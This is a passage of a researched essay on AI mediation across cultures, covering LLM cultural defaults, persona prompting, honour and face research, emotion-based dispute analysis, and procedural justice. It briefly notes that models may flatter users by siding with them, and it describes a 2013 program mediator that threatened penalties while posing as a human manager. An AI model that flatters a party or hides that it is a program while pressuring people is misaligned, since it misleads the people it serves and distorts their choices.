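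The finding may not hold for other models. Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, ran similar tasks on eight models with more questions and found that the language made little difference overall. GPT-4.1 was sensitive to language in two of the four main experiments, and ERNIE in one. They could not repeat the original study exactly because its questions were not public. They also made the models give reasons for their answers, which may have changed the answers. The journal that published the original study declined their criticism, saying it did not fundamentally challenge the conclusions.

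Language can still affect practical advice. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses to culturally anchored mental health attitudes*, ChatGPT-4o rated how likely it was to recommend that a friend see a therapist, averaging 81.2 when the key message was in English and 72.3 when it was in Chinese. Whether the person described lived in China or the United States made no significant difference. In the audit, by contrast, GPT-5.4's responses varied with the user's country but not significantly with the language. Developers would have to test each new model, since these effects evidently do not carry over from one to the next.

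#### Playing a native speaker

An easier method is to write in English and tell the model to take on a cultural role. In *Culture-Conscious AI for Conflict Resolution Coaching*, Kim, a mediator and arbitrator, and Fong, a coach, recommend this to managers preparing for a difficult conversation. They say it only partly corrects a model's bias and that someone who knows the culture should check the result. They cite a study of *taarof*, an Iranian system of ritual politeness, in which models behaved correctly only 34–42% of the time.

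In *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (August 2026), Won and Hu found that having a model answer in English as a "native speaker" of another language is a poor substitute for having it answer in that language. They compared the two methods in 12 languages, using eight models and 600 questions from an English-language advice forum. For the native-language answers, they translated the questions into each language and the models' answers back into English.

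The models also had to choose between confronting the other person, withdrawing, and redirecting the conflict, for example by proposing a compromise or bringing in a mediator.

| How the model answered | Confront | Redirect | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 34.1% | 52.0% | 13.9% |
| English, as a native speaker of another language | 32.3% | 53.4% | 14.3% |
| In the other language | 28.8% | 57.6% | 13.5% |

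The role moved the rate of confrontation only about a third of the way from ordinary English to the other language. It also changed the open-ended advice. One user complained about a boyfriend who answers all criticism with "I didn't mean to". The advice in Korean was to tell him that the feedback was meant to help the relationship, not to attack him. The advice from the "Korean" role in English was to tell him to take responsibility. In general, the role produced warmer words but less concrete advice, with less help in planning what to say.

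These patterns largely held when Won and Hu reworded the role, kept only the best translations and had another model rate a sample of the answers. But Won and Hu warn that their results don't show how real Koreans or Iranians would respond. Advice written in Korean could be just as wrong about Koreans as advice from a model told to act as a Korean. A developer who tells a model to act as an Acholi elder therefore has no reason to assume that it will judge a dispute as an elder would.

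### From advising one person to mediating between two

All this evidence on default values comes from questionnaires or advice. An adviser serves the person who asks, while a mediator also has to deal with someone who may want the opposite.

This difference could change the audit's results. In most of its dilemmas, the user wants something that family or colleagues oppose. The student who wants to leave university feels "suffocated", and the bride does not want to give up her career. An answer that takes the user's side will usually count as individualist. Some of the apparent individualism may therefore come from LLMs' tendency to agree with their users.

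The audit used only the student's account, so it does not show whether the model favoured individual choice or was flattering the student. A further test could use a message from his father, saying that the family has gone into debt for the degree and that his son now wants to abandon it. If the model told the father to stand firm, its original answer was probably flattery, but if it told him to let his son choose, it did favour individual choice.

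In a mediation, father and son would both talk to the same system, and an instruction to stay neutral might stop it from siding with either. Its values could still affect which questions it asks and which solutions it suggests. Suppose it proposes that the son finish the year, then leave and repay part of the loan from his wages. An interest-based mediator might be pleased with this, since both get something. But the proposal treats a family decision as a bargain between two individuals, and it leaves out the uncle who lent the money. Some families would be glad to keep the uncle out of it, while others would think the mediator had misunderstood the quarrel.

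AgentMediation comes closest here to testing this in mediation. The dead sheep case had a Chinese setting and a mediator from a people's mediation committee, but it still led to percentages and instalments. The system's default model, DeepSeek-V3, was also Chinese. However, the researchers had supplied the stages, the facts and the demand for a solution with a legal basis, so the case cannot show what DeepSeek would have done without them.

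To separate the two influences, researchers would have to run the same disputes with different instructions and then with different models. So far, the evidence that developers' choices shape AI mediation is much stronger than the evidence that a model's own values do. This should make it somewhat easier to build a different kind of mediator, because a prompt or a menu is easier to change than a model.

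### Is the average opinion a standard of good advice?

Advice that differs from local opinion is not necessarily bad, even if a survey benchmark measures that opinion correctly. In the audit's dilemma about a woman's career, the user has been married for six months and wants to keep her job, but her husband and both families expect her to leave it. If an accurate survey found that 70% of people in her country agreed with her husband, that would help a model predict what her relatives will say, but it would not show that she ought to resign. Some of the 70% may hold that view because they benefit from wives staying at home.

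A national average also hides differences between women and men, between generations, and between city and village. Jeripity Venkata accepts that the audit does not measure what users from these countries want. In *CultureConverse*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that country labels hide such differences. Instead of relying on a national average, they test models with simulated users from 58 groups in East and Southeast Asia, who reveal their circumstances over several messages.

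In one example, a Malaysian Chinese father is arranging a tea ceremony at a hotel for his child's wedding. He wants to burn incense, but the hotel has fire rules. The model should help him find out what is allowed and get it in writing. An example this specific fits one man's problem much better than a national average could, but someone still has to decide what counts as good help. The researchers' system used a standard familiar to American lawyers, counting a written clause as a success and reliance on a verbal promise as a failure.

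Survey results are still useful as evidence of what may happen. If the wife follows a model's advice to insist on her career, and that advice doesn't account for what her husband's family might do, she could lose her home or be in danger. The model's default also has no better claim to be a standard than the survey average does, since the wife didn't choose the people who rated the model's answers. "It is your decision" may sound neutral to someone who already believes it, but a person who puts duty to the family first will hear it as taking sides.

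The problem is harder for a mediator, because the husband is also a party. A mediator that treated the average as correct would side with him before he had spoken, and one that followed an individualist default would side with her. In customary settlement, community norms are part of the standard and relatives help enforce the result, so an agreement that all the relatives reject may not last. But women often had little say in making those norms. A mediator could tell the couple that their families will probably object if she goes on working, and ask how they would deal with that, without treating the objection as a reason for her to resign.

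## What happens when the parties come from different cultures?

The wife and husband in that dilemma disagreed about her career, but they knew the same family rules. Parties from different countries may also disagree about what counts as an insult, how much anger is acceptable, and whether an apology is decent or humiliating. A mediator then has to interpret each side's behaviour as well as the quarrel. Researchers have tried software in this role, first with American and Turkish students and more recently in simulated conversations.

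### Dignity, face and honour

Psychologists often sort cultures into three kinds according to where a person's worth comes from. *Are Mediterranean Societies “Cultures of Honor?”* (Vignoles, Kirchner-Häusler and colleagues, 2024) describes each kind as a "cultural logic", a set of shared beliefs and practices built around a central theme.

In a dignity culture, everyone has an equal, inherent worth that an insult cannot easily take away. People are supposed to follow their own conscience and leave wrongdoers to the law. Researchers usually classify North America and north-western Europe as dignity cultures.

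In a face culture, of which East Asia is the usual example, other people grant worth to those who fulfil the duties of their role. People lose face by neglecting these duties and protect it through humility and restraint.

In an honour culture, people must claim their worth and defend it in public, and one person's conduct affects the whole family. Researchers think honour cultures developed where people lived off herds, which are easy to steal, and could not rely on the law. Honour requires honesty as well as toughness, and it often requires different things of men and women. The label has been applied to the Middle East, the Mediterranean, Latin America and the southern United States.

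The table shows what the theory predicts. Hale and colleagues summarise the predictions about anger in their paper on KODIS, the collection of jersey disputes. Kirchner-Häusler, Uskul and colleagues (2025) summarise those about apology in *The role of apology beliefs for apology tendencies across cultures*.

| Culture | Expected response to an insult | What an apology tends to mean |
|---|---|---|
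| Dignity | A shrug, or anger that others accept as self-interest | Taking responsibility for a wrong |
| Face | Restraint, because retaliation costs more face | Remorse and a wish to restore harmony |
| Honour | Open anger, especially if the insult touches the family | Moral integrity, or an admission of weakness |

Suppose an American importer calls a Turkish supplier a cheat in front of the supplier's sons. According to the theory, the importer may see this as hard bargaining, while the supplier cannot discuss prices until someone has made amends for the insult. A mediator who told them both to discuss only prices would unintentionally side with the importer.

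### Does honour discourage apologies?

Some evidence supports the prediction. Lin, Caluori and colleagues (2022), in *From virility to virtue*, asked 246 students in Turkey and 174 in the United States to imagine that they had wronged a friend, for example by gossiping, and to write what they would say. Two coders counted concessions such as saying sorry or accepting responsibility. Over four scenarios, the Turkish students made 2.34 concessions on average and the Americans 5.39. But their average ratings of how much they wanted to apologise were much closer, at 3.87 and 4.26, so part of the difference may be in how people word an apology.

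Lin and colleagues also compared US states. In more than 2.5 million speeches, members of Congress from states with a stronger honour culture used fewer words of apology. The researchers measured honour culture using factors such as a state's gun laws, executions and killings that began as arguments, so the measure may partly reflect other political differences.

In the last experiment, shifting people's idea of honour from reputation towards moral integrity made those in honour cultures more willing to apologise. A mediator could do the same by telling the supplier that an honourable man admits his mistakes.

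Kirchner-Häusler and colleagues found less support for the theory in a larger study, a survey of 5,296 people in 14 societies. In every region, people who thought apologies were moral and effective were generally more willing to make one. The strength of a society's honour norms did not predict whether people had apologised for a past wrong, and was only weakly linked to being less willing to apologise (p = 0.06). An earlier study by some of the same researchers had found fewer apologies where honour norms were stronger. Because the results are mixed, a mediator should not assume that a Turkish party will refuse to apologise.

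Honour may also affect the person who is owed an apology. According to *The role of honour in interpersonal, intrapersonal and intergroup processes*, a review of the research, Mexicans were less likely than people from the northern United States to forgive damage to their reputation if the offender made no amends. Where both patterns hold, an apology is harder to get but more necessary. In a sulha, the notables deal with this by doing much of the begging on the offender's behalf.

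How often people move may explain such differences better than nationality does. In *Socio-Ecological Hypothesis of Reconciliation*, Komiya, Ozono and colleagues (2020) propose that an apology works best in communities where people stay for life, and compensation works best where people often move. If so, two Americans who have been neighbors for forty years might need an apology more than two people who have just moved into the same building in Tokyo.

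### Anger in the jersey disputes

The 4,061 participants in KODIS came from more than 75 countries. Some argued with people from their own country, others with foreigners or with GPT-4. Before the dispute, each answered 18 questions about dignity, face and honour, such as whether people must always be ready to defend their honour. People who scored high on dignity also tended to score slightly higher on face (a correlation of 0.17), and those who scored high on face tended to score very slightly higher on honour (0.07), so the three did not behave like opposites.

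Hale and colleagues then sorted countries with similar scores into five clusters:

- Poland, Greece, Mexico and Turkey
- the Netherlands, Germany, the United Kingdom, the United States and Canada
- Italy, France and Portugal
- Nigeria and South Africa
- Sweden

The second cluster is close to what the theory calls dignity cultures. But Poland is unexpectedly grouped with Mexico and Turkey, and Sweden has its own cluster based on only 12 disputes. No East Asian country appears, so the clusters cannot show whether face cultures form a group.

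GPT-4o rated six emotions, including anger and compassion, in each message. In a sample of 406 disputes, these ratings alone explained almost half of the variation in how participants felt about the process and the other party. *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution* (2025) reports that recognised emotion can explain more than 40% of the variation in some outcomes, compared with about 5% in earlier research on negotiation. An AI mediator could therefore detect from emotion that someone feels badly treated, even if they never say so.

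The researchers fitted a statistical model to half of the disputes between Americans, then tested how well it predicted satisfaction in the other disputes. It predicted satisfaction less well for some countries.

| Country | Variation explained, both parties from that country | Variation explained, parties from different countries |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.6% | 22.7% |
| Canada | 21.1% | 21.4% |
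| United Kingdom | 18.8% | 21.5% |
| Mexico | 13.7% | 17.0% |
| South Africa | 4.7% | 15.7% |

GPT-4o may have misread the South Africans' messages, or anger may have had less to do with how they judged a dispute. Hale and colleagues think both kinds of problem probably occur, but they had no human ratings from these countries to check this. The figures for mixed disputes are higher for the four countries other than the United States, perhaps because many of the foreigners came from countries more like the United States.

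An AI mediator that learned to recognize anger from American examples could interrupt two South Africans who were content to argue. It could also miss a dispute in which someone had gone quiet to save face.

### A computer mediator that makes threats

Experiments with computer mediators began long before LLMs. Salmon, Gelfand and colleagues (2013), in *Cultural contingencies of mediation*, paired 55 American students with 55 Turkish students, each in their own country. The students played tenants in a dispute over noise, rubbish, parking, a patio and a basketball court. They had 28 minutes to talk by video, in English, and earned points based on the terms they agreed on.

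Eighteen pairs had no mediator, 18 had a program that suggested terms, and 19 had a program that could also punish them. Both programs looked for trades that would benefit both tenants, such as giving one the patio and the other the court. The programs sent text messages as "Jordan", the building manager, and the researchers told the students that Jordan was a trained, experienced mediator. Two pairs included someone who doubted that Jordan was real, so the researchers left them out and analysed the other 53.

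The second program used what researchers call manipulative mediation, which pushes people towards a deal with threats and rewards, though here it had only penalties. If a tenant made no offers, made very one-sided ones or rejected good ones, Jordan first sent a warning. Jordan could then put the tenant on probation (a loss of 60 points), complain to the tenant's employer (90) or recommend eviction (120). A pair that reached no agreement got only 280 points each. This stretches the definition of mediation, since Jordan could not impose an agreement but could punish a tenant for holding out.

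The researchers judged each agreement by its Pareto efficiency, which depends on how many other agreements would have improved on it:

Efficiency = 1000 × [1 − better / (better + worse)]

A "better" agreement would help at least one tenant without hurting the other, and a "worse" one would do the reverse. An agreement with 20 better alternatives and 180 worse ones would score 900. The pairs averaged 758.

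Neither program improved the agreements overall, but the threatening one helped pairs who had been reluctant to involve a mediator and harmed those who had wanted one. The regression results imply that, compared with the average of the three conditions, it raised scores by about 165 points for pairs one standard deviation below the average in receptiveness to a mediator and lowered them by about 130 for pairs one standard deviation above it.

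Trust in the other party (p < 0.01) showed the same pattern as openness to mediation (p = 0.02). The pattern fell just short of statistical significance for willingness to make concessions (p = 0.07) and for confidence and interest in dealing with unfamiliar cultures (p = 0.06). The program that only suggested terms made no significant difference to any kind of pair.

Pressure had less effect on how people felt. Among pairs with the threatening program, those unwilling to concede were more satisfied with the outcome than those willing to, but overall satisfaction showed no such pattern.

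The program threatened eight of its 18 pairs and punished only one, so Salmon and colleagues cannot say whether the threats mattered or whether it was enough for the pairs to know that Jordan could make them.

The experiment also had no pairs from a single country, so it cannot show that culture affected the results. Earlier studies within one culture had found that pressure works best in difficult disputes. The American and Turkish students rated the mediator's fairness about equally, but they believed the mediator was a person. If they had known that Jordan was a program, they might have laughed at the threats or resented them more. A real service could hardly keep up the pretence, since it would be frightening people with a manager who did not exist.

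### Training models on simulated conflicts

In *CC-MEDIATION*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead measure success by whether a mediator makes people more accepting of cultural difference. They base this measure on Milton Bennett's theory of six stages of intercultural sensitivity. The remarks in the table are invented examples about a guest who keeps his shoes on indoors.

| Stage | Attitude to the difference | Example |
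|---|---|---|
| 0. Denial | Does not see it as cultural | "They're only shoes." |
| 1. Defense | Sees it as a threat | "In our country, we keep our homes clean." |
| 2. Minimization | Assumes that everyone is the same underneath | "Everybody wants a clean home." |
| 3. Acceptance | Regards the other way as equally valid | "You have another way of showing respect." |
| 4. Adaptation | Can see the matter from within the other culture | "To you, it's rude to ask a guest to undress his feet." |
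| 5. Integration | Moves easily between cultures | "I take them off at my parents' and keep them on at yours." |

Bennett calls the first three stages (denial, defense and minimization) ethnocentric because people in them judge others by their own culture. A speaker in denial needs a gentle hint from the mediator that culture is involved, while one in defense needs to hear what the two sides share. Stressing common ground to a speaker in minimization would reinforce their tendency to overlook cultural differences, so the mediator should ask that person to describe their own customs.

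The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to write 1,661 conversations in English, most of about ten messages. Two simulated people from different countries begin with an ordinary task, usually choosing a gift for a friend. At a random point, one of them is instructed to express the stage of denial, defense or minimization. A mediator then comments once, the conversation continues, and GPT-4o-mini labels the stage of each later message.

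In one example, Ryan from Cyprus and Mia from Singapore are choosing a housewarming present for Laura. Ryan says that neighbours who drink heavily can liven a place up, and Mia replies that her culture values respect and considers such people immature. Without a mediator, they quarrel until Mia ends the conversation. In a second version, a mediator says that both want Laura to be happy in her new home and asks what makes a good neighbour. Mia still objects to heavy drinking but now explains why, and the model labels all her later messages as acceptance.

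#### How the scores work

The first score, trajectory AUC (area under the curve), measures how far a speaker moves and how long the change lasts:

AUC = ∫₀¹ p(τ) dτ

Here *τ* is time, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and *p* is the number of stages the speaker has moved since just before the mediator's comment. A speaker who goes straight from defense to acceptance and stays there scores about 2. A speaker who reaches acceptance halfway through that time scores about 1.

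The second score, the signed Wasserstein-1 distance, allows for uncertainty about the stage. The labelling model gives each stage a probability, and the score measures how far that probability moves along the scale:

W₁ = sign(E[after] − E[before]) × Σ |F_before(i) − F_after(i)|, for i = 0 to 4

*E* is the average stage, and *F(i)* is the probability that the stage is *i* or lower. Suppose the model assigns probability 1 to Mia being at defense before the mediator speaks, and equal probabilities to minimization and acceptance afterwards.

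| Stage | Before | After | F before | F after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Denial | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1. Defense | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2. Minimization | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3. Acceptance | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4. Adaptation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The differences add up to 1.5, and the average stage has risen from 1 to 2.5, so the score is +1.5. Half of the probability has moved up one stage and the other half has moved up two.

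Under both scores, every step up the scale counts as progress, including the step from denial to defense. In another sample conversation, Omar first dismisses the difference between his choice of gift and his friend's, then insists on his own. Lee and colleagues describe the conversation as getting worse, but under their scoring he moves up a stage.

#### Results before and after training

The researchers first asked six models when a mediator should step in. The models chose the right message in 11.3% to 35.8% of the 158 test conversations, compared with about 17% for random guessing. (The paper's summary says all six scored below 33%, but its table shows two above that.) The models usually chose a message that came too early, and reasoning step by step made five of the six less accurate.

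When the models were told the right moment to comment, their comments averaged an AUC of 0.68 to 1.44. With a description of the speaker's stage and the recommended response, the averages rose slightly, to between 0.74 and 1.54. The researchers' generated reference comments averaged 1.64.

They then fine-tuned three of the smaller models, which means training them further, on the other 1,503 conversations.

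| Model | Right moment, before | Right moment, after | AUC when timing was right, before | AUC when timing was right, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.7% | 98.1% | 0.52 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22.0% | 96.9% | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Phi 3.5 mini | 11.3% | 91.8% | 0.41 | 0.71 |

The improvement in timing is very large, but it may be partly due to how the researchers created the conversations. Real people seldom signal their attitudes clearly, whereas the instructions for denial and minimization required set phrases, such as "live and let live", which a model can learn to spot without understanding a conflict.

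The gains in AUC are less certain. Before training, the models intervened at the right moment in only 18 to 52 conversations, so the two columns mostly cover different conversations. In those where both versions of a model got the timing right, the gains ranged from 0.06 to 0.18 and could easily be due to chance. However, another LLM rated the comments of Llama and Gemma as following the recommended strategy much more closely after training. Llama's rating rose from 2.90 to 4.69 out of five.

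The training also carried over poorly to new countries, which is a serious weakness in a mediator meant to work across cultures. When the researchers removed every conversation involving China, Canada or Japan from the training data and tested the models on those conversations, Llama's timing score fell to 84.2% and its strategy rating to 2.0.

All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, and today's are far more capable, so their low starting scores are a poor guide to current systems. But a better model would not correct a fault in the scale.

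### Is acceptance a neutral goal?

Bennett's scale ranks the view that cultures are different but equally valid above the view that some values hold for everyone. Many people would reject that ranking, including religious believers and human rights lawyers. Suppose a woman tells her uncle that forcing anyone to marry is just wrong, and he answers that their family and her friends' families have different customs, each valid in its way. Lee and colleagues give "that's just wrong" as a typical sign of defense. The uncle could therefore score as accepting and the niece as defensive, and a mediator trained to raise scores would try to change her attitude instead of his.

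In the scale's defence, acceptance does not require agreement. Mia still objects to heavy drinking, and in a quarrel between neighbours it seems reasonable to want each person to understand the other's reasons. Transformative mediators aim for something similar when they encourage recognition. Lee and colleagues also warn against using the framework to make people comply or to suppress legitimate disagreement by calling it ethnocentric. But neither score distinguishes a legitimate objection from a prejudice, so following the warning depends entirely on whoever uses the system.

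Another problem is that people may express acceptance they don't feel. A party who wants to save face, or just to end an unpleasant conversation, may say that both customs have their merits while remaining as angry as before. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their scores measure what a speaker expresses and cannot fully separate a real change of attitude from tact.

The simulated speakers could not have changed their minds, because they were instructed never to change their cultural values or admit they were wrong. Any progress was in how they talked about the disagreement. After the mediator's comment, Ryan and Mia politely discuss good neighbours for four messages and never return to the question of what to buy Laura.

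The researchers also compared the scores with human ratings. Six people read 30 conversations and rated whether the mediator's comment would lead them to see the other speaker's perspective as equally valid. These ratings correlated with AUC at 0.64. The correlation fell to 0.37 for ratings of whether the comment had helped the two speakers understand each other. A high score is therefore only modest evidence that a mediator improved understanding.

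Politeness can be useful even when it is insincere. An insincere handshake still counts in a sulha because the whole village has seen it. A kind remark in a private chat has no such audience and doesn't commit anyone to anything, so a mediator who hears one should ask what each person will now do.

### The danger of national stereotypes

Ryan, who likes having heavy drinkers next door, comes from a set of scenarios based on the World Values Survey. His scenario turns a difference between two populations' answers into one man's fixed belief, which he explains by saying what people in Cyprus enjoy. Lee and colleagues reply that each scenario concerns a single value rather than a person's whole identity, that the stages describe messages rather than people, and that the pairs of countries are meant to start a disagreement, not to portray anyone. These are sensible precautions for reading the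 data, but a model trained on 1,500 conversations in which people's countries explain their opinions may still learn to expect the same of real people.

Labels for whole cultures are also unreliable. Vignoles and colleagues surveyed 2,942 students in 11 societies and 5,471 adults in 14, asking what they valued themselves and what they thought their society valued. People in the Middle East and North Africa reported the strongest honour norms, followed by south-eastern Europeans. Spaniards and Italians, whom researchers have often treated as members of honour cultures, were similar to the British, Americans, Japanese and Koreans. A mediator that assumed a Spaniard's complaint was a matter of honour would be wrong about Spain, and might be wrong about the person too. The student survey covered only each country's ethnic majority, so its averages are an even weaker guide to, for example, a Kurd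 from Turkey.

The models tested so far lean moderately towards individual choice by default, so a mediator that ignores culture is not neutral. A better approach is to ask the parties themselves. In KODIS, participants decided how much a refund, the reviews and an apology mattered to them, which allowed for cultural differences without assuming any. In the Turkish-American experiment, how a pair felt about the mediator and each other predicted the effect of pressure. An AI mediator could ask each party in private what would settle the matter, whether an apology is important, and who else has to accept the result.

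Direct questions suit some people better than others, and a party protecting face may give a polite answer instead of a true one. Language is another difficulty. The Turkish students negotiated in English with people who had mostly grown up speaking it, and Lee and colleagues note that the more fluent party may have an advantage that a mediator needs to manage. An AI system could let each party write in their own language, but it would have to translate an insult or an evasive reply without softening it or making it worse.

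## How can a mediator's fairness be assessed across traditions?

An AI mediator that softens an insult in translation may calm a quarrel, but it may also deprive the insulted party of an apology. Two people could read the same transcript and disagree about whether that was fair. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied what makes people regard a procedure as fair, and their research on procedural justice is the best evidence of the extent of such disagreements.

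### What people look for

John Thibaut and Laurens Walker, who began this research in the United States, distinguished control over the process, such as the chance to present evidence, from control over the decision. People in their experiments preferred to control the process themselves and leave the decision to a third party, as in adversarial procedure. They also thought a procedure was fairer if it let them argue their case, even when they lost. *Reactions to Procedural Models for Adjudicative Conflict Resolution* reports an experiment in which 178 people in the United States, Britain, France and West Germany rated four procedures. According to *Cultural Influence on Judgments of Fairness*, a review of the research, adversarial procedure was the favourite even in France and Germany, where the courts did not use it.

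Allan Lind and Tom Tyler later proposed that having a voice matters mainly because it shows people their standing in the group. People who get a proper hearing conclude that the group accepts them as full members. In this theory, a procedure seems fair to people if they trust the person in charge to care about their needs, if they are treated with respect, and if the decision is neutral, meaning it rests on an open and accurate view of the facts.

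*Procedural Context and Culture* (Lind, Tyler and Huo, 1997) tested the theory in other countries by asking more than 700 students in the United States, Germany and Hong Kong to recall a recent dispute and rate how it had gone. Voice and fairness had a correlation of 0.57, which fell to 0.10 once the researchers controlled for trust, respect and neutrality, as the theory predicts. The results did not differ significantly among the three places. In a second study, 181 American and 164 Japanese students rated several ways of handling an imaginary dispute. The only clear cultural difference was that respect was more closely tied to fairness for the Americans (0.66) than for the Japanese (0.35).

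Lind and colleagues conclude that people define procedural fairness in much the same way in very different cultures. They studied only university students, but the groups differed in their values, including how much hierarchy they accepted.

### Who minds being ignored?

People may agree about what is fair and still differ in how much unfairness bothers them. *Culture and Procedural Justice* (Brockner, Ackerman and colleagues, 2001) links this difference to power distance, which is how far people accept that those at the top decide without consulting those below. In the first experiment, 136 American and 118 Chinese students imagined working for a company during a reorganisation. Some read that their new manager consulted the staff, and others that the manager decided alone. They rated how committed they would feel to the company, from one to five. A second experiment compared 183 Americans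 with 114 Mexicans on a seven-point scale.

| Participants | Commitment if not consulted | Commitment if consulted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans (first experiment) | 2.63 | 3.57 | 0.94 |
| Chinese | 3.27 | 3.60 | 0.33 |
| Americans (second experiment) | 3.05 | 4.56 | 1.51 |
| Mexicans | 3.80 | 4.81 | 1.01 |

All four groups preferred a manager who consulted them, but the Chinese and Mexican students minded less when the manager did not. In the second experiment, how far a person accepted hierarchy, known as power distance, explained this difference better than nationality did. The same pattern appeared among 253 employees of a drug company in Guangzhou. Those low in power distance were more satisfied with their jobs if they had a say at work (a correlation of 0.35), while for those high in it the correlation was close to zero. The effects were small. Across the four studies,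 the interaction between voice and power distance explained an extra 1% to 4% of the variation in people's answers.

Brockner and colleagues also examined real disputes that German and Hong Kong students recalled. Voice correlated with satisfaction at 0.70 in Germany and 0.50 in Hong Kong. Lind and colleagues had earlier found that voice correlated with fairness almost equally in the two places, at 0.55 and 0.54. Most of the students were probably the same in both studies, since they came from the same two universities and the numbers nearly match. Together, the papers suggest that the Hong Kong students recognised an unfair procedure as readily as the Germans did but were less dissatisfied with it. An evaluator who measured only satisfaction could therefore give a good rating to a mediator who ignores people used to being ignored.

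Power distance also affects why people accept a decision. Tyler, Lind and Huo (2000), in *Cultural Values and Authority Relations*, surveyed about 300 employees in the United States about a dispute involving their supervisor. For employees low in power distance, how the supervisor treated them had about three times the weight of the outcome (0.71 to 0.22). For those high in power distance, the outcome mattered more than the treatment (0.59 to 0.31). Tyler and colleagues infer that mediation will work better with people low in power distance, because a mediator can treat everyone well but cannot give everyone what they want. That inference is hard to reconcile with the disputes that students recalled, in which those from Hong Kong, who accepted hierarchy more, had turned to third parties more often than the Americans or Germans.

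### Preferring a procedure and finding it fair

The psychologist Kwok Leung compared the procedures that Americans and Hong Kong Chinese prefer. *Procedural Justice and Culture* (1986) found that Americans preferred an adversarial procedure to a non-adversarial one, while the Chinese were indifferent. The Chinese seem to have liked the control that the adversarial procedure gave them but disliked the confrontation. A year later, Leung found that Chinese students leaned towards bargaining and mediation. Both groups gave harmony the same weight, although anthropologists had expected the Chinese to lean this way because they valued harmony more. The Americans expected a court hearing to restore harmony, while the Chinese expected talks to do so.

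Morris, Leung and Iyengar (2004), in *Person perception in the heat of conflict*, repeated the comparison with 141 American and 133 Hong Kong students. The students imagined that their car had knocked over a man pushing a bicycle, who later demanded money, and they rated four procedures on seven-point scales. In the inquisitorial procedure, the judge works with a single investigator instead of hearing one from each side.

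| Procedure | Willing to use it (US / Hong Kong) | Expected harmony (US / Hong Kong) | Expected fairness (US / Hong Kong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 3.47 / 4.21 | 2.72 / 3.75 | 3.97 / 3.82 |
| Mediation | 4.85 / 5.03 | 3.23 / 3.85 | 4.54 / 4.56 |
| Adversarial hearing | 4.78 / 4.28 | 2.79 / 2.81 | 4.87 / 5.68 |
| Inquisitorial hearing | 4.56 / 4.00 | 3.34 / 3.02 | 4.60 / 5.05 |

The Hong Kong students expected the adversarial hearing to be the fairest of the four, but they were more willing to use mediation. Asking people which mediator or procedure they would choose therefore doesn't measure fairness alone.

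The preferences were also easy to change, and what people think of their opponent may matter as much as their culture. The first column shows students who knew nothing about the cyclist. Others read gossip that he had yelled at a child and refused to compromise with his friends over a film. Among Hong Kong students who read the gossip, willingness to bargain was lower, at 3.03, about the same as among Americans who read it, and willingness to use the adversarial hearing was higher, at 5.31. The overall difference between the countries fell just short of statistical significance (p < 0.07).

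### Outsiders and insiders

People who agree that a mediator should be respectful and neutral may still disagree about which behavior is respectful or neutral. *Cultural Influence on Judgments of Fairness* reports that people in Hong Kong and Japan thought it considerate of a supervisor to discuss an employee's personal difficulties with the rest of the team in the employee's absence, while people in Britain and the United States thought it inconsiderate. In another of the paper's examples, Brazilian negotiators interrupted each other almost ten times as often as Americans or Japanese did, so an interruption is weaker evidence of disrespect in Brazil.

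What people regard as neutral also varies. According to the review, where power distance is high, people expect a high-status third party to step in and help settle the matter, while elsewhere people see the same behaviour as taking sides. A study of family court mediation in Maryland is consistent with the second pattern. Parents rated mediators who used more directive methods lower on respect and neutrality, according to Resolution Systems Institute, a non-profit that collects research on mediation.

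Traditions disagree most sharply about whether a mediator should have ties to the parties. Wehr and Lederach (1991) studied the Central American peace process of the late 1980s, especially mediation within Nicaragua, and found that it depended on *confianza*, a relationship of trust. The mediators came from inside the conflict, and the paper calls them "insider-partials", in contrast to the "outsider-neutrals" common in post-industrial societies. Lederach saw this first hand as the only foreigner on a team that mediated between Nicaragua's Sandinista government and Indians who wanted to run their own affairs, as Mehuron's *Nicaragua's Homegrown Agents of Peace* (1991) reports. In a recorded talk, *Conflict Management in Other Countries*, Lederach describes partiality in Latin America and the Middle East as a resource, because a partial mediator belonged to the network and was someone people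 could trust.

The research on students gives this view some support, even outside Latin America. Lind and colleagues found that trust was more closely tied to fairness in disputes where people relied mainly on a third party (0.73) than in those they handled themselves (0.56). In their second study, neutrality was less closely tied to fairness when a third party took part. But only 74 students in the first study had relied mainly on a third party, and one of the two trust questions was whether "the other person tried to be fair to me", which most people would take to mean their opponent.

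An insider would fail a standard checklist at the first question, whether the mediator has ties to either side. An evaluator could instead ask whether both sides know about the ties and accept them, and whether the mediator has ever told his or her own side something it did not want to hear. Roepstorff and Bernhard (2013) point out in *Insider Mediation in Peace Processes* that it is often unclear who is an insider. For example, a bishop from the capital may be an insider to the government but an outsider to a coastal village.

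An AI mediator has ties to the company that built it, and may have ties to a party that pays for it, as when a bank sends thousands of borrowers to the same online service. These ties should be questioned just as an elder's would be, even though the AI has no relatives in the village and so looks like a perfect outsider. It also cannot earn trust as an insider does, by having to live among the disputants after the settlement.

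### Does a question mean the same to everyone?

Comparing ratings from different groups makes sense only if a question means the same to all of them. Researchers call this measurement invariance. Suppose a person feels that a mediation had a certain level of fairness, *F*, and gives a survey answer, *A*:

A = a + bF + error

Here *a* is the level at which answers start, and *b* is how far an answer rises when felt fairness rises by one point. Researchers check three things in turn:

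1. The same questions belong together in every group. Otherwise "fairness" is a different idea in each.
2. The groups have the same *b*. Otherwise nobody can compare how strongly fairness goes with something else, such as keeping an agreement.
3. The groups have the same *a*. Otherwise nobody can compare their average ratings.

Suppose that *b* is 1 in two communities, but people in the second think it rude to criticise a mediator and so add a point to their ratings. If felt fairness is 4 in the first community and 3 in the second, both will report 4, and an evaluator would see no difference between a good mediator and a mediocre one.

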